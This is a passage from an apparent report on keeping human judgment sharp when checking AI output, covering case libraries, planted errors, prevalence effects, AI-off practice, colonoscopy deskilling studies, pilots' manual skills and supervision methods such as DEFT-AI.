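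Aviation has gone further than medicine in replacing early practice with simulation. Pilots traditionally built up hours in small aircraft before an airline would train them. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, introduced the multi-crew pilot licence as an alternative. Trainees do at least 240 hours of flying and simulator work combined, much of it in a simulated airliner with a second pilot. They normally make only about a dozen take-offs and landings in the real airliner before they start supervised work as co-pilots.

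Airlines on several continents have kept hiring these pilots, so the training probably hasn't failed badly. But nobody has randomly assigned trainees to the two routes, and airlines select their cadets carefully, so good results may owe as much to selection as to the simulator. The licence is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because regulators require an airliner simulator to match data from the real aircraft, and nobody holds an AI-played patient to a comparable standard. And while the licence replaced much of the practice that came before the apprenticeship, it kept the apprenticeship itself, in which a new co-pilot spends years flying with an experienced captain.

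### Three thousand thyroid nodules

A case library helped less with reading medical images, which is closer to a checker's work than keyhole surgery is. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) recruited 26 doctors from six South Korean hospitals who had less than a year's experience of thyroid ultrasound. The doctors judged whether 120 nodules (lumps in the thyroid gland) were benign or malignant. They then went through an online library of 3,000 more, each labelled with the correct diagnosis, and retook the test.

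Their average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%, or about four more correct answers out of 120. The 18 radiology residents improved from 69.9% to 74.2%. The other eight, from surgery, endocrinology and family medicine, hardly improved, from 63.9% to 64.4%. Lee and colleagues think the radiology residents benefited because they already knew more about ultrasound and kept seeing images in lectures and conferences. If so, a library may add to ordinary training but not replace it.

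The doctors did not get better at recognising malignant nodules, identifying 70.2% of them before using the library and 69.6% afterwards. Any improvement came from calling fewer benign nodules malignant, and taken alone, that change was small enough to be due to chance. The study had no group that took the test twice without using the library, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same 120 images again. No one tested the doctors again weeks later.

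This may be partly because the library showed each image together with its diagnosis, so the doctors never had to commit to an answer and find out they were wrong. They spent an average of 222 minutes on 3,000 images, or about four and a half seconds each. Lee and colleagues suggest adding explanations and immediate feedback, as question banks do. A library that made trainees answer first would be closer to the supervised routine work it is supposed to replace, though it would also take much longer to complete.

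Results elsewhere are mixed too. Shaw and colleagues describe one trial in which people learning to spot hip fractures with help from AI improved their scores by 9%, while a control group did not improve. In another trial, medical students who had used AI on one set of chest X-rays did no better on the next set without it.

### What AI takes out of the pile

A library may be most useful for showing trainees the cases that AI has removed from their work. As a made-up example, suppose a screening service takes 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. An AI system clears 70% of the normal scans without a person reading them and passes on everything else.

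| | Without AI | After AI clears 70% of the normal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scans to read | 9,900 | 2,970 |
| Scans with cancer | 100 | 100 |
| All scans to read | 10,000 | 3,070 |
| Share with cancer | 1% | 3.3% |
| Normal scans for each cancer | 99 | about 30 |

Trainees benefit from seeing about 33 cancers in every 1,000 scans instead of ten. But they lose 6,930 normal scans, because the software clears the plainest ones and leaves those with dense tissue, old scars or odd shadows. A trainee who sees only the remaining scans will learn what normal looks like from unusual examples. The same could happen to a junior lawyer who reviews only the emails that software could not sort.

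The table also assumes that the AI never clears a scan that shows cancer. If it wrongly clears five of the 100 cancers, those five are among 6,935 cleared scans, or about one in 1,400. A person checking this AI most needs to recognise these cases, but trainees will not see them in their daily work. They are found only when a patient returns with symptoms or someone rereads a sample of the cleared scans.

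A hospital can restore most of this because it still has the cleared scans. It could give trainees a random sample of those from patients whose next scan was also clear, and add every cancer the AI is known to have missed. At the thyroid study's pace of four and a half seconds each, reading all 6,930 would take about eight and a half hours, but that is too fast to read a mammogram properly. Nobody knows how many normal scans a trainee needs, so the hospital would have to guess the sample size.

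### How often the errors should appear

Libraries also tend to contain far more disease than clinics do. In the thyroid library, 51% of the nodules were malignant, while most nodules that doctors find in clinics are benign. This makes training efficient, but how often people expect to find something affects how hard they look and how readily they raise an alarm.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) then tested radiologists by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to ordinary screening work over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session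 where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

A trainee who scores well on a library full of cancers may therefore miss a much larger share of them in a clinic. Lowering the library's proportion of cancers to the clinic's 1% would solve that problem, but trainees would then have to read about 100 scans to practise on one cancer. A sensible compromise is to teach with a set of scans in which cancers are common and test with one in which they are rare.

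People who check a good AI's work face the same difficulty in their daily work, as Lord Sales fears. Planted errors could give them more to find. If a firm's AI gets one research note in 200 wrong, the firm could add nine notes that each contain a planted error. A junior who checks all 209 would then come across ten errors instead of one.

Wolfe and colleagues have some evidence for a version that takes fewer resources. They reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare. The gain came largely from people becoming more willing to report a target, which also produces false alarms. The consequences can range from a lawyer spending an hour on a sound citation to a patient having an unnecessary biopsy.

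### What people learn from planted errors

The most informative experiment on this comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), in which engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated assistant. When something broke, the assistant raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all of the students that the assistant could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of the students also saw it fail, when it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults.

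In the test that followed, the assistant worked properly for the first nine faults, then missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| What went wrong in the test | Students who had only been warned | Students who had met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% failed to notice in time | 18% failed to notice in time |
| Second missed fault | 22% failed to notice in time | 18% failed to notice in time |
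| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters accepted it | About three-quarters accepted it |

Training with faults that the alarm missed made students much better at noticing the next one, while a warning alone did little. But the students who had learned not to rely on the alarm trusted the assistant's diagnoses as much as everyone else did. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the assistant gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent.

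The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance. The warned group caught up after a single failure, which suggests that the training gave students one early experience of the system failing that they would otherwise have had on the job. It is better to have that experience in training when the job is flying a spacecraft or reading mammograms.

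Dietrich Manzey, who worked on both experiments, and Raja Parasuraman later concluded in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated entirely. Training reduced one kind of error by more than three-quarters at the first failure but had no effect on another. A hospital would therefore need to plant both missed findings and false ones, and should still expect some of each to get through.

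In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied planted errors on a larger scale, with 917 students in a beginners' programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in words and an AI system wrote it. Whenever the code was correct, a second step secretly added a small bug, such as counting each item twice or starting a loop one place too late, and checked that the program still ran but failed its tests. The students then had to read and repair the code.

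When the first code a student received for a task had a planted bug, the student's next step solved the problem 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the error was the AI's own. The planted bugs were easier to fix because the software put them only in code that was already correct, so the gap doesn't show that students were learning to find bugs. Students typically changed about four characters to fix a planted bug, compared with 24 for the AI's own errors. The platform also told students that the code had failed and showed them a failed test. They practised finding and fixing an error they knew was there, while a professional checker first has to suspect one. About nine in ten of the AI's replies contained faulty code, so students had little reason to assume the code was right.

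Many students said the exercise had helped them read and debug code, and one compared it to training with chess puzzles. Pădurean and colleagues did not test whether the exercise improved these skills, and they recommend a controlled trial to find out.

Medical trials with flawed AI output have mostly measured how poorly people perform, without training them to improve. *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025) showed final-year medical students ten answers from an older version of ChatGPT, five of them wrong. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, which cites the study, reports that the students were about 56% accurate at identifying the errors. If that figure covers all ten answers, guessing would have been nearly as accurate. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*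 (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 111 students, found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. The students' confidence did not reliably indicate when they were wrong.

Teaching people about AI does not seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial of AI-trained doctors that Sánchez describes, found that planted errors lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Evaluations of shorter courses have often measured something other than error detection. After the 30-minute workshop described in *Beyond the Black Box*, the share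 of residents who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60% to 80%, but nobody tested whether they could find an error.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) combined a lecture with practice. They had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case, consult an AI chatbot and rank them again. With AI, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether their answers had improved. Hayden and colleagues recommend that a teacher go through the case with students afterwards. That would matter most for the 26 who became less accurate, because they may otherwise leave believing that the AI corrected them.

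People can also learn errors from flawed AI output. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had volunteers classify tissue samples for an invented disease with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about certain samples, then classify more samples alone. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people kept making the AI's mistake after they stopped using it, which is mis-skilling in the strict sense. A warning reduced this effect, and the wording "20% wrong" worked better than the equivalent "80% correct". But warned volunteers who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it. Trainers who plant errors therefore have to tell trainees what they missed, or the exercise may do some harm.

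None of these 2025 and 2026 studies tested whether trainees given practice with planted errors later catch more new errors in AI output than trainees given none. The case for such training in medicine and law still depends largely on the spacecraft research.

### Whether the next model will make the same mistakes

A fair objection to planted errors is that they train people for a model that the hospital or firm will soon replace. Airport security has dealt with a similar problem for more than two decades. Software there adds images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real passengers' bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. This can keep screeners alert and measure their performance, but terrorists may use weapons that aren't in the image library.

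Jason McCarley and colleagues (2004) studied what people learn from this sort of practice by having volunteers search X-rays of cluttered bags for knives. The volunteers got steadily better over five sessions. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising knives once they looked at them, but no better at searching. They did worse when the researchers introduced knives of unfamiliar shapes, though some of their skill carried over.

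The Auckland bugs show how much planted errors can differ from natural ones. Software that adds a four-character slip to correct code gives students practice at finding slips, but the AI's own failures more often came from misunderstanding the task. Organisations can make planted errors more realistic by collecting real errors from the system they use and replacing old examples when the system changes. A new model will still make mistakes that nobody has collected, and the rarest will take longest to appear.

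Trainees can also practise habits that depend less on what the error looks like. A lawyer who opens every cited source will find an invented case whichever model produced it. In the spacecraft experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had earlier checked 89% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, while those who accepted it had checked 49%. But checking isn't always enough, because about a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all of the evidence against it and needed to understand it better.

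### Practice when nothing is at stake

People may also behave differently when no patient or client depends on the answer. David Gur and colleagues (2008) found that nine radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than in a laboratory. Trainees' results on simulated cases may therefore understate how well they would do on real ones, and trainees may not practice the care that the exercise is meant to teach. Simulated cases also have no client waiting for the work, so trainees do not learn to check it under that kind of time pressure.

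Organisations can address this by planting errors in real work, as airports do. Checkers can't tell the tests from genuine cases, so they have to take both seriously. Somebody must remove each planted error before anyone acts on it. This is easy in airport screening, where the software identifies the test as soon as the screener presses a button, but harder when a false result sits in a patient's record overnight.

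The checkers also need to agree to planted errors beforehand. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch them. When this became public in 2021, a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing, although the researchers said they had made sure that none of the faults reached the finished software. An employer could avoid most of this kind of anger by telling staff that it plants errors, but not where, and by using the results for teaching before using them in appraisals.

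### Who writes and marks the cases

Someone has to know the correct answer to each case. AI can write cases quickly, but it still needs supervision. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a 2026 review, reports that experts often judged AI-written cases to be accurate, especially for common conditions. But in one of the studies it covers, 20% of the items did not meet the standard for medical accuracy. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* describes a course in which students presented AI-generated cases and teachers corrected them in class. The students acknowledged that without the teachers they might have learned the mistakes. Such mistakes do more harm in an exercise with planted errors, because a trainee may be marked wrong for spotting one that nobody planted.

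Some fields can get around the shortage of experts by marking trainees' work against test results or measurements. For their test, Lee and colleagues used nodules that surgeons had removed and pathologists had examined. The Auckland software checked every bug against the course's tests before a student saw it. Shaw and colleagues list many systems that can distinguish expert surgeons from novices by their movements, most with accuracy above 80%. However, this is easier than telling a third-year resident what to do differently.

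Law has no equivalent of the pathology result that can confirm a diagnosis. Whether a junior should have distinguished an earlier case is open to argument, so a partner has to read the answer to mark it. The partner can write the exercise once and give it to every junior for several years, whereas feedback on a live memo helps one person. The profession could also share exercises, as medical schools share examination questions. Shared exercises would suit settled points of law, such as whether a limitation period has expired. They would be less useful for teaching a junior what a particular client wants, because the partner would have to invent the client.

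## Does regular practice without AI build and keep judgment?

Besides writing practice cases, hospitals and firms can exercise people's judgment by having them do some of their ordinary work with the AI switched off. No study has tested how much of this practice a person needs, or whether it makes anyone better at catching AI errors. The closest research is on colonoscopy. After AI came into routine use at four Polish centres, experienced doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

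### How each design would run

Employers can choose between four designs, and the table gives an example of each.

| Design | Hospital | Law firm | Software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without AI, then unlock it after a test | A resident reads scans alone until they pass a test on scans with known diagnoses | A trainee researches and drafts alone until a partner approves an unaided note | A new engineer fixes bugs by hand until they can trace a fault in unfamiliar code |
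| Scheduled AI-off sessions | One clinic a week runs without AI | Each lawyer answers one research question a month without AI | Each engineer fixes one bug a fortnight without an agent |
| Commit-first | The doctor records possible diagnoses before the AI's list appears | The junior writes down a likely answer and its weak points, then asks the AI | The engineer writes down the suspected cause, then starts the agent |
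| AI-off examinations | Doctors read a set of test scans once a year | Lawyers solve a problem from a fixed bundle of sources | Engineers debug a program on a computer with no AI |

Building a skill requires a different kind of practice from maintaining one. Withholding AI from beginners is meant to build skill, and does nothing for a consultant who has already used AI for ten years. Scheduled sessions without AI suit people who can already do the work. A beginner who works without AI one day a week gets only about a fifth of the practice that earlier trainees got. Having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's could both build and maintain skill, since it applies to every case. An examination teaches little by itself, but it shows who needs more practice.

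Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that some hospitals are already adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic practice without AI. Lord Sales goes further and proposes training some lawyers without AI.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

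*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that experts can lose a skill after using AI. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. As part of a trial, the software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, while the doctors got used to the software.

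The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before installation, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

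These doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. If AI caused the drop, doing nearly half of the procedures without it was not enough to prevent the drop.

But the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so nobody can check whether the doctors hurried.

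The results with AI also suggest that something else contributed to the drop. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it before installation. That difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the new patients had fewer adenomas. Much of the drop also came from one centre, where the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the combined rate at the other three fell from 24.7% to 20.2%. That centre's rate was unusually high at the start, and such rates tend to fall back on their own.

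Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov think this means that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching (their letter appeared beside one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). A doctor with this habit could still recognise an adenoma but might not look in the right place. Patients would be no better off than if the doctor had lost the skill, but a habit may be easier to correct.

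The study covered only experienced doctors, but it matters indirectly for beginners because experienced doctors teach them. A senior doctor who searches less carefully will correct fewer of a trainee's omissions. Caosun and Aral (2026), who model the economics of AI and skill, warn that apprenticeships and residencies depend on practitioners who can still teach.

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication of the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also worked on. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 in each phase. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more.

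| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more with AI. Their detection rate also looks higher after AI than before it, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The estimates are precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely in either group. They are less reliable for the less experienced doctors, three of whom did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

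In the Polish study, doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas in the Norwegian study they had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a month without AI might restore careful searching better than one day a week without it, but nobody has compared the two.

The Japanese study doesn't fit that explanation easily. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it for three years. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who started with high detection rates got better at unaided colonoscopy, and those who started with low rates stayed about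 the same. But people often improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group that never used AI, so it could have missed a small loss.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked alongside automation for much longer than doctors. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations* after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, such as when the pilots are not busy, and to emphasise hand-flying in training. The alert was advisory and did not set a number of hours for hand-flying. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

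In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested which skills last by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that flying requires. Some lost track of where they were without the map display, were unsure which navigation step came next, or failed to recognise that an instrument had broken.

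The pilots took the test only once, so we can't tell whether they had ever been better at these tasks. But Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled earlier research on skills that people had stopped using and also found that mental skills faded more than physical ones. Manual skills can fade too. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This is a reason to keep practicing without AI throughout a career.

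Checking a legal memo or a diagnosis is more like noticing a broken instrument than steering. A lawyer who writes a note by hand from cases that AI selected is practising something like steering. To practise judgment, the lawyer would have to choose the cases, decide what to look up next and notice when an argument is missing. Similarly, an engineer should start from the user's complaint, before anyone has found the faulty file.

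Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at the thinking tasks. This suggests people can keep some judgment by staying mentally involved while they use the machine. A doctor can do this by predicting the AI's answer before looking at it, so this commit-first approach is worth trying for senior staff as well as trainees.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, has made a demand like the aviation regulator's. In an October 2026 practice note, it asks solicitors to remain able to carry out and scrutinise legal work without AI, according to Legal Cheek's *Overreliance on tech could create skills gap*. Its president, Brett Dixon, warned of a "catastrophic gap of future legal skills and knowledge". Practice notes set out what the Law Society regards as good practice, but a separate body regulates the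 profession. A firm that wanted to follow this one would need to test whether its solicitors can still do the work, and separately whether they can scrutinise it, since a solicitor may write a good legal note unaided and still accept a bad one from AI.

### Building a skill

Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have periodic sessions without AI and structured tests of competence. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could be a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until they have to work without it. But no one has compared trainees who had to pass a test before using AI with trainees who had it from the start.

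The little evidence on beginners mildly favours AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so one talented trainee could explain the difference. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, then about 100 more before they got AI. Their experience was closer to training first and getting AI later, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the early practice.

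Commit-first rests on the theory that an early suggestion stops people from forming their own ideas. Van Zyl (2026) makes this argument about psychologists in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, and Sánchez recommends that doctors form hypotheses before they consult AI, but neither tested the theory. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) tested something similar with volunteers making choices about nutrition. When the volunteers chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, their final choices improved but they showed no measurable learning. They did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and left them to work out the answer.

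This is evidence against the idea that committing to an answer is enough to teach someone. However, the volunteers had no supervisor to correct their first answers, whereas junior doctors traditionally do. A hospital that adopts commit-first should therefore keep the trainee's first answer and have someone discuss it with them, at least for a sample of cases.

People can also become careless in their first attempt when they know that help is coming. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) had volunteers search artificial mammograms, once knowing that computer marks would appear later and once without any marks. The volunteers looked at less of the image before the marks appeared when they expected them. They did not miss significantly more of the targets that the computer left unmarked, but they weren't radiologists and the experiment was short.

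### How much practice is enough

No study has compared different amounts of practice without AI, such as one day a week and one day a month. The colonoscopy studies can't show how much is enough, because doctors in Poland and Japan both did a large share of their work without AI, and only the Polish doctors seemed to get worse.

Existing rules ensure that people keep practising, but they are of little help in deciding how much people should practise without AI. US regulations require radiologists who read mammograms to read at least 960 every two years, while England's breast screening programme expects 5,000 a year, about ten times the US rate. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. None of these rules specifies how much of the work should be done without automated help.

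Instead of choosing a fixed amount of practice, an employer could measure skill and give more practice to anyone who slips. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. This works for a whole department but not for a single doctor. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would require about 800 colonoscopies without AI before the fall and 800 after it, and few doctors would do that many without AI in a year. An exam in which everyone reads the same recorded cases would need far fewer cases, because differences between patients would no longer obscure the result.

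### Practising for a job that no longer exists

Some people, including some Anthropic engineers who weren't worried about losing their skills, object that practising without AI is a waste of time because nobody will work without it in future. The usual answer is that systems fail. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that cyberattacks could leave doctors without AI support. That risk justifies some practice in hospitals, but it is a weaker reason for practice in law firms, which can usually wait a day for their software to come back.

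A better reason to practise without AI is that checkers need the skill even while the AI is working. A radiologist must be able to search an unmarked image to find a cancer that the software missed. This practice should therefore cover only tasks that help people notice mistakes in judgment. Lawyers don't need to practise formatting citations by hand, and engineers don't need to retype standard code.

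The objection is strongest when AI has become very reliable at a task. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, argues that firms should then give juniors work that AI can't yet do and hold them accountable for it. Her economic model assumes that people acquire judgment through unassisted practice with real consequences, so it isn't evidence that they do. The work AI can't do is also often the hardest, and beginners have to start with something easier. Routine cases may still be the best practice for them, even when nobody needs a human to do that work.

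### What patients and clients lose

If AI helps a doctor find disease, switching it off for practice could harm a patient. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a sizeable polyp in about eight more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. A 2026 analysis of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, also supports giving AI to trainees.

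It is less clear that these extra findings prevent cancer. In the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and AI made little difference to the number of advanced ones. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, as the Polish study suggests, trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI will also exaggerate how much AI helps.

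Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI distracts doctors from dangerous growths. In the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Okumura's team replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them, and that the patient groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. The team's explanation seems more likely, but it also shows how uncertain the benefit to patients is.

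The loss from working without AI is clearer in breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. At those rates, a service that screened 100,000 women and worked without AI one day in five would find about 28 fewer cancers than if it used AI every day.

The service could avoid most of that loss by having radiologists read each scan alone and record a decision before seeing the AI's. Every woman would still get the benefit of the AI, although the radiologists would save less time. Law firms and software teams can do the same by running the AI on a junior's finished memo or bug fix. This is harder in colonoscopy because the doctor examines the bowel while withdrawing the instrument and would have to go back for a second look.

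### Getting round the rule

The Polish doctors couldn't get around the AI-off days because the system switched itself off. A law firm can block AI on its own computers, but a trainee with a deadline can still ask a chatbot on their phone. Whoever reads the finished note may not notice, as the insolvency case showed.

Trainees can also satisfy a commit-first rule without thinking, by typing the same three common diagnoses for every patient with chest pain. They have some reason to, since the rule makes the work slower and less pleasant. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that required them to give their own answer first. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most.

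Supervisors can make evasion less useful by asking trainees about their work. A junior who has read the cases can explain why they rejected one, and an engineer who found a bug can describe the wrong guesses that came first. Supervised examinations without AI, like the programming contests that Yao studied, are also hard to evade. An employer that holds them could police daily work less, provided that people who fail get time to practise rather than losing their jobs.

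## How apprenticeships are being redesigned

Trainees spend only part of their week on practice cases and AI-off sessions. The rest of the time they do real work with AI available, and what they learn depends largely on how their seniors supervise them. Medicine, software and law all have new designs for this supervision, most of which require trainees to explain and defend work they did with AI. No programme using these designs seems to have published how many AI errors its graduates catch. The best evidence comes from older technologies that moved juniors away from the work, and from a rule that cut doctors' training hours.

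### DEFT-AI on one patient

DEFT-AI, which Abdulnour and colleagues proposed for medicine, is a conversation between a supervisor and a trainee who has used AI on a case. For example, a resident might ask a chatbot why a 60-year-old man is short of breath and slightly feverish, then tell the supervisor that the man has pneumonia.

The supervisor starts with the *diagnosis*. She asks the resident to summarise the case, say which causes came to mind before the chatbot answered, and show her the prompt. The resident had typed the man's age and symptoms but left out a knee operation two weeks earlier. The chatbot ranked pneumonia first and put a lung clot near the bottom of its list, although lung clots are more common after surgery.

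Next she asks for the *evidence* for and against pneumonia. The man has no cough and his chest X-ray is clear. She asks whether the resident opened the guideline that the chatbot cited, and the resident admits they didn't. If she suspects that the resident relies too much on AI, she can have them present the next patient without it.

In the *feedback* step, the resident speaks first and says they stopped considering other causes once they saw the list. The supervisor adds that the summary was already weak because it left out the operation. In the *teaching* step, she explains why surgery makes clots more likely and which scan to order. She also shows the resident how to give the chatbot the full history and ask what evidence would count against its first answer.

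She ends with a *recommendation* about how the resident should use AI from now on. Abdulnour and colleagues describe two styles. A "centaur" gives some tasks to the AI and keeps the critical decisions, while a "cyborg" works with the AI throughout and repeatedly refines its output. They recommend the centaur style when a task is risky or uncertain and the cyborg style when it is well defined and safe. *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education* (Chang and Day, 2025), a set of training slides for medical teachers, adds that the supervisor should decide whether to supervise the resident's AI use directly or indirectly.

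Nothing the chatbot wrote about this patient was false, so looking up its claims would not have revealed the problem. The supervisor found it by asking what the resident had typed, but she also had to know that a recent operation matters. Chang and Day imagine a less confident supervisor, uncomfortable with AI and worried that it "knows" more. They suggest that teachers and trainees learn together. That seems reasonable for learning to write prompts, but if neither knows the medicine, they may just agree with the chatbot.

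A five-step conversation about every patient would take much of a morning. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for hospital doctors who teach, reduces it to three questions: what the trainee asked the AI, how they verified the answer, and how it changed their thinking. The slides allow three minutes for these questions at each presentation, or half an hour for ten patients. They also recommend a commit-first rule, which helps with the third question because a resident who has already read the chatbot's list may not accurately remember what they thought before. The slides suggest replacing one written case report in each block of training with an oral presentation given without notes or AI.

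The method requires no new software, so even a doctor working almost alone in a small hospital could use it. In *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), the American allergy society AAAAI recommends it to people who train specialists. The University of California, San Francisco introduces teachers to it in *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. Its spread is weak evidence that it works, since a short list of questions is easy to adopt.

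### When a trainee may work alone

Medical teachers use the term *entrustable professional activity* for a task they can hand over to a trainee in stages, such as admitting a patient overnight. The supervisor watches at first, later stays within reach, and eventually lets the trainee do it alone. Quinn argues that dental schools should entrust AI-related tasks only to students who have shown that they can work without AI and can judge how far to trust it. Students would still take some later assessments without AI.

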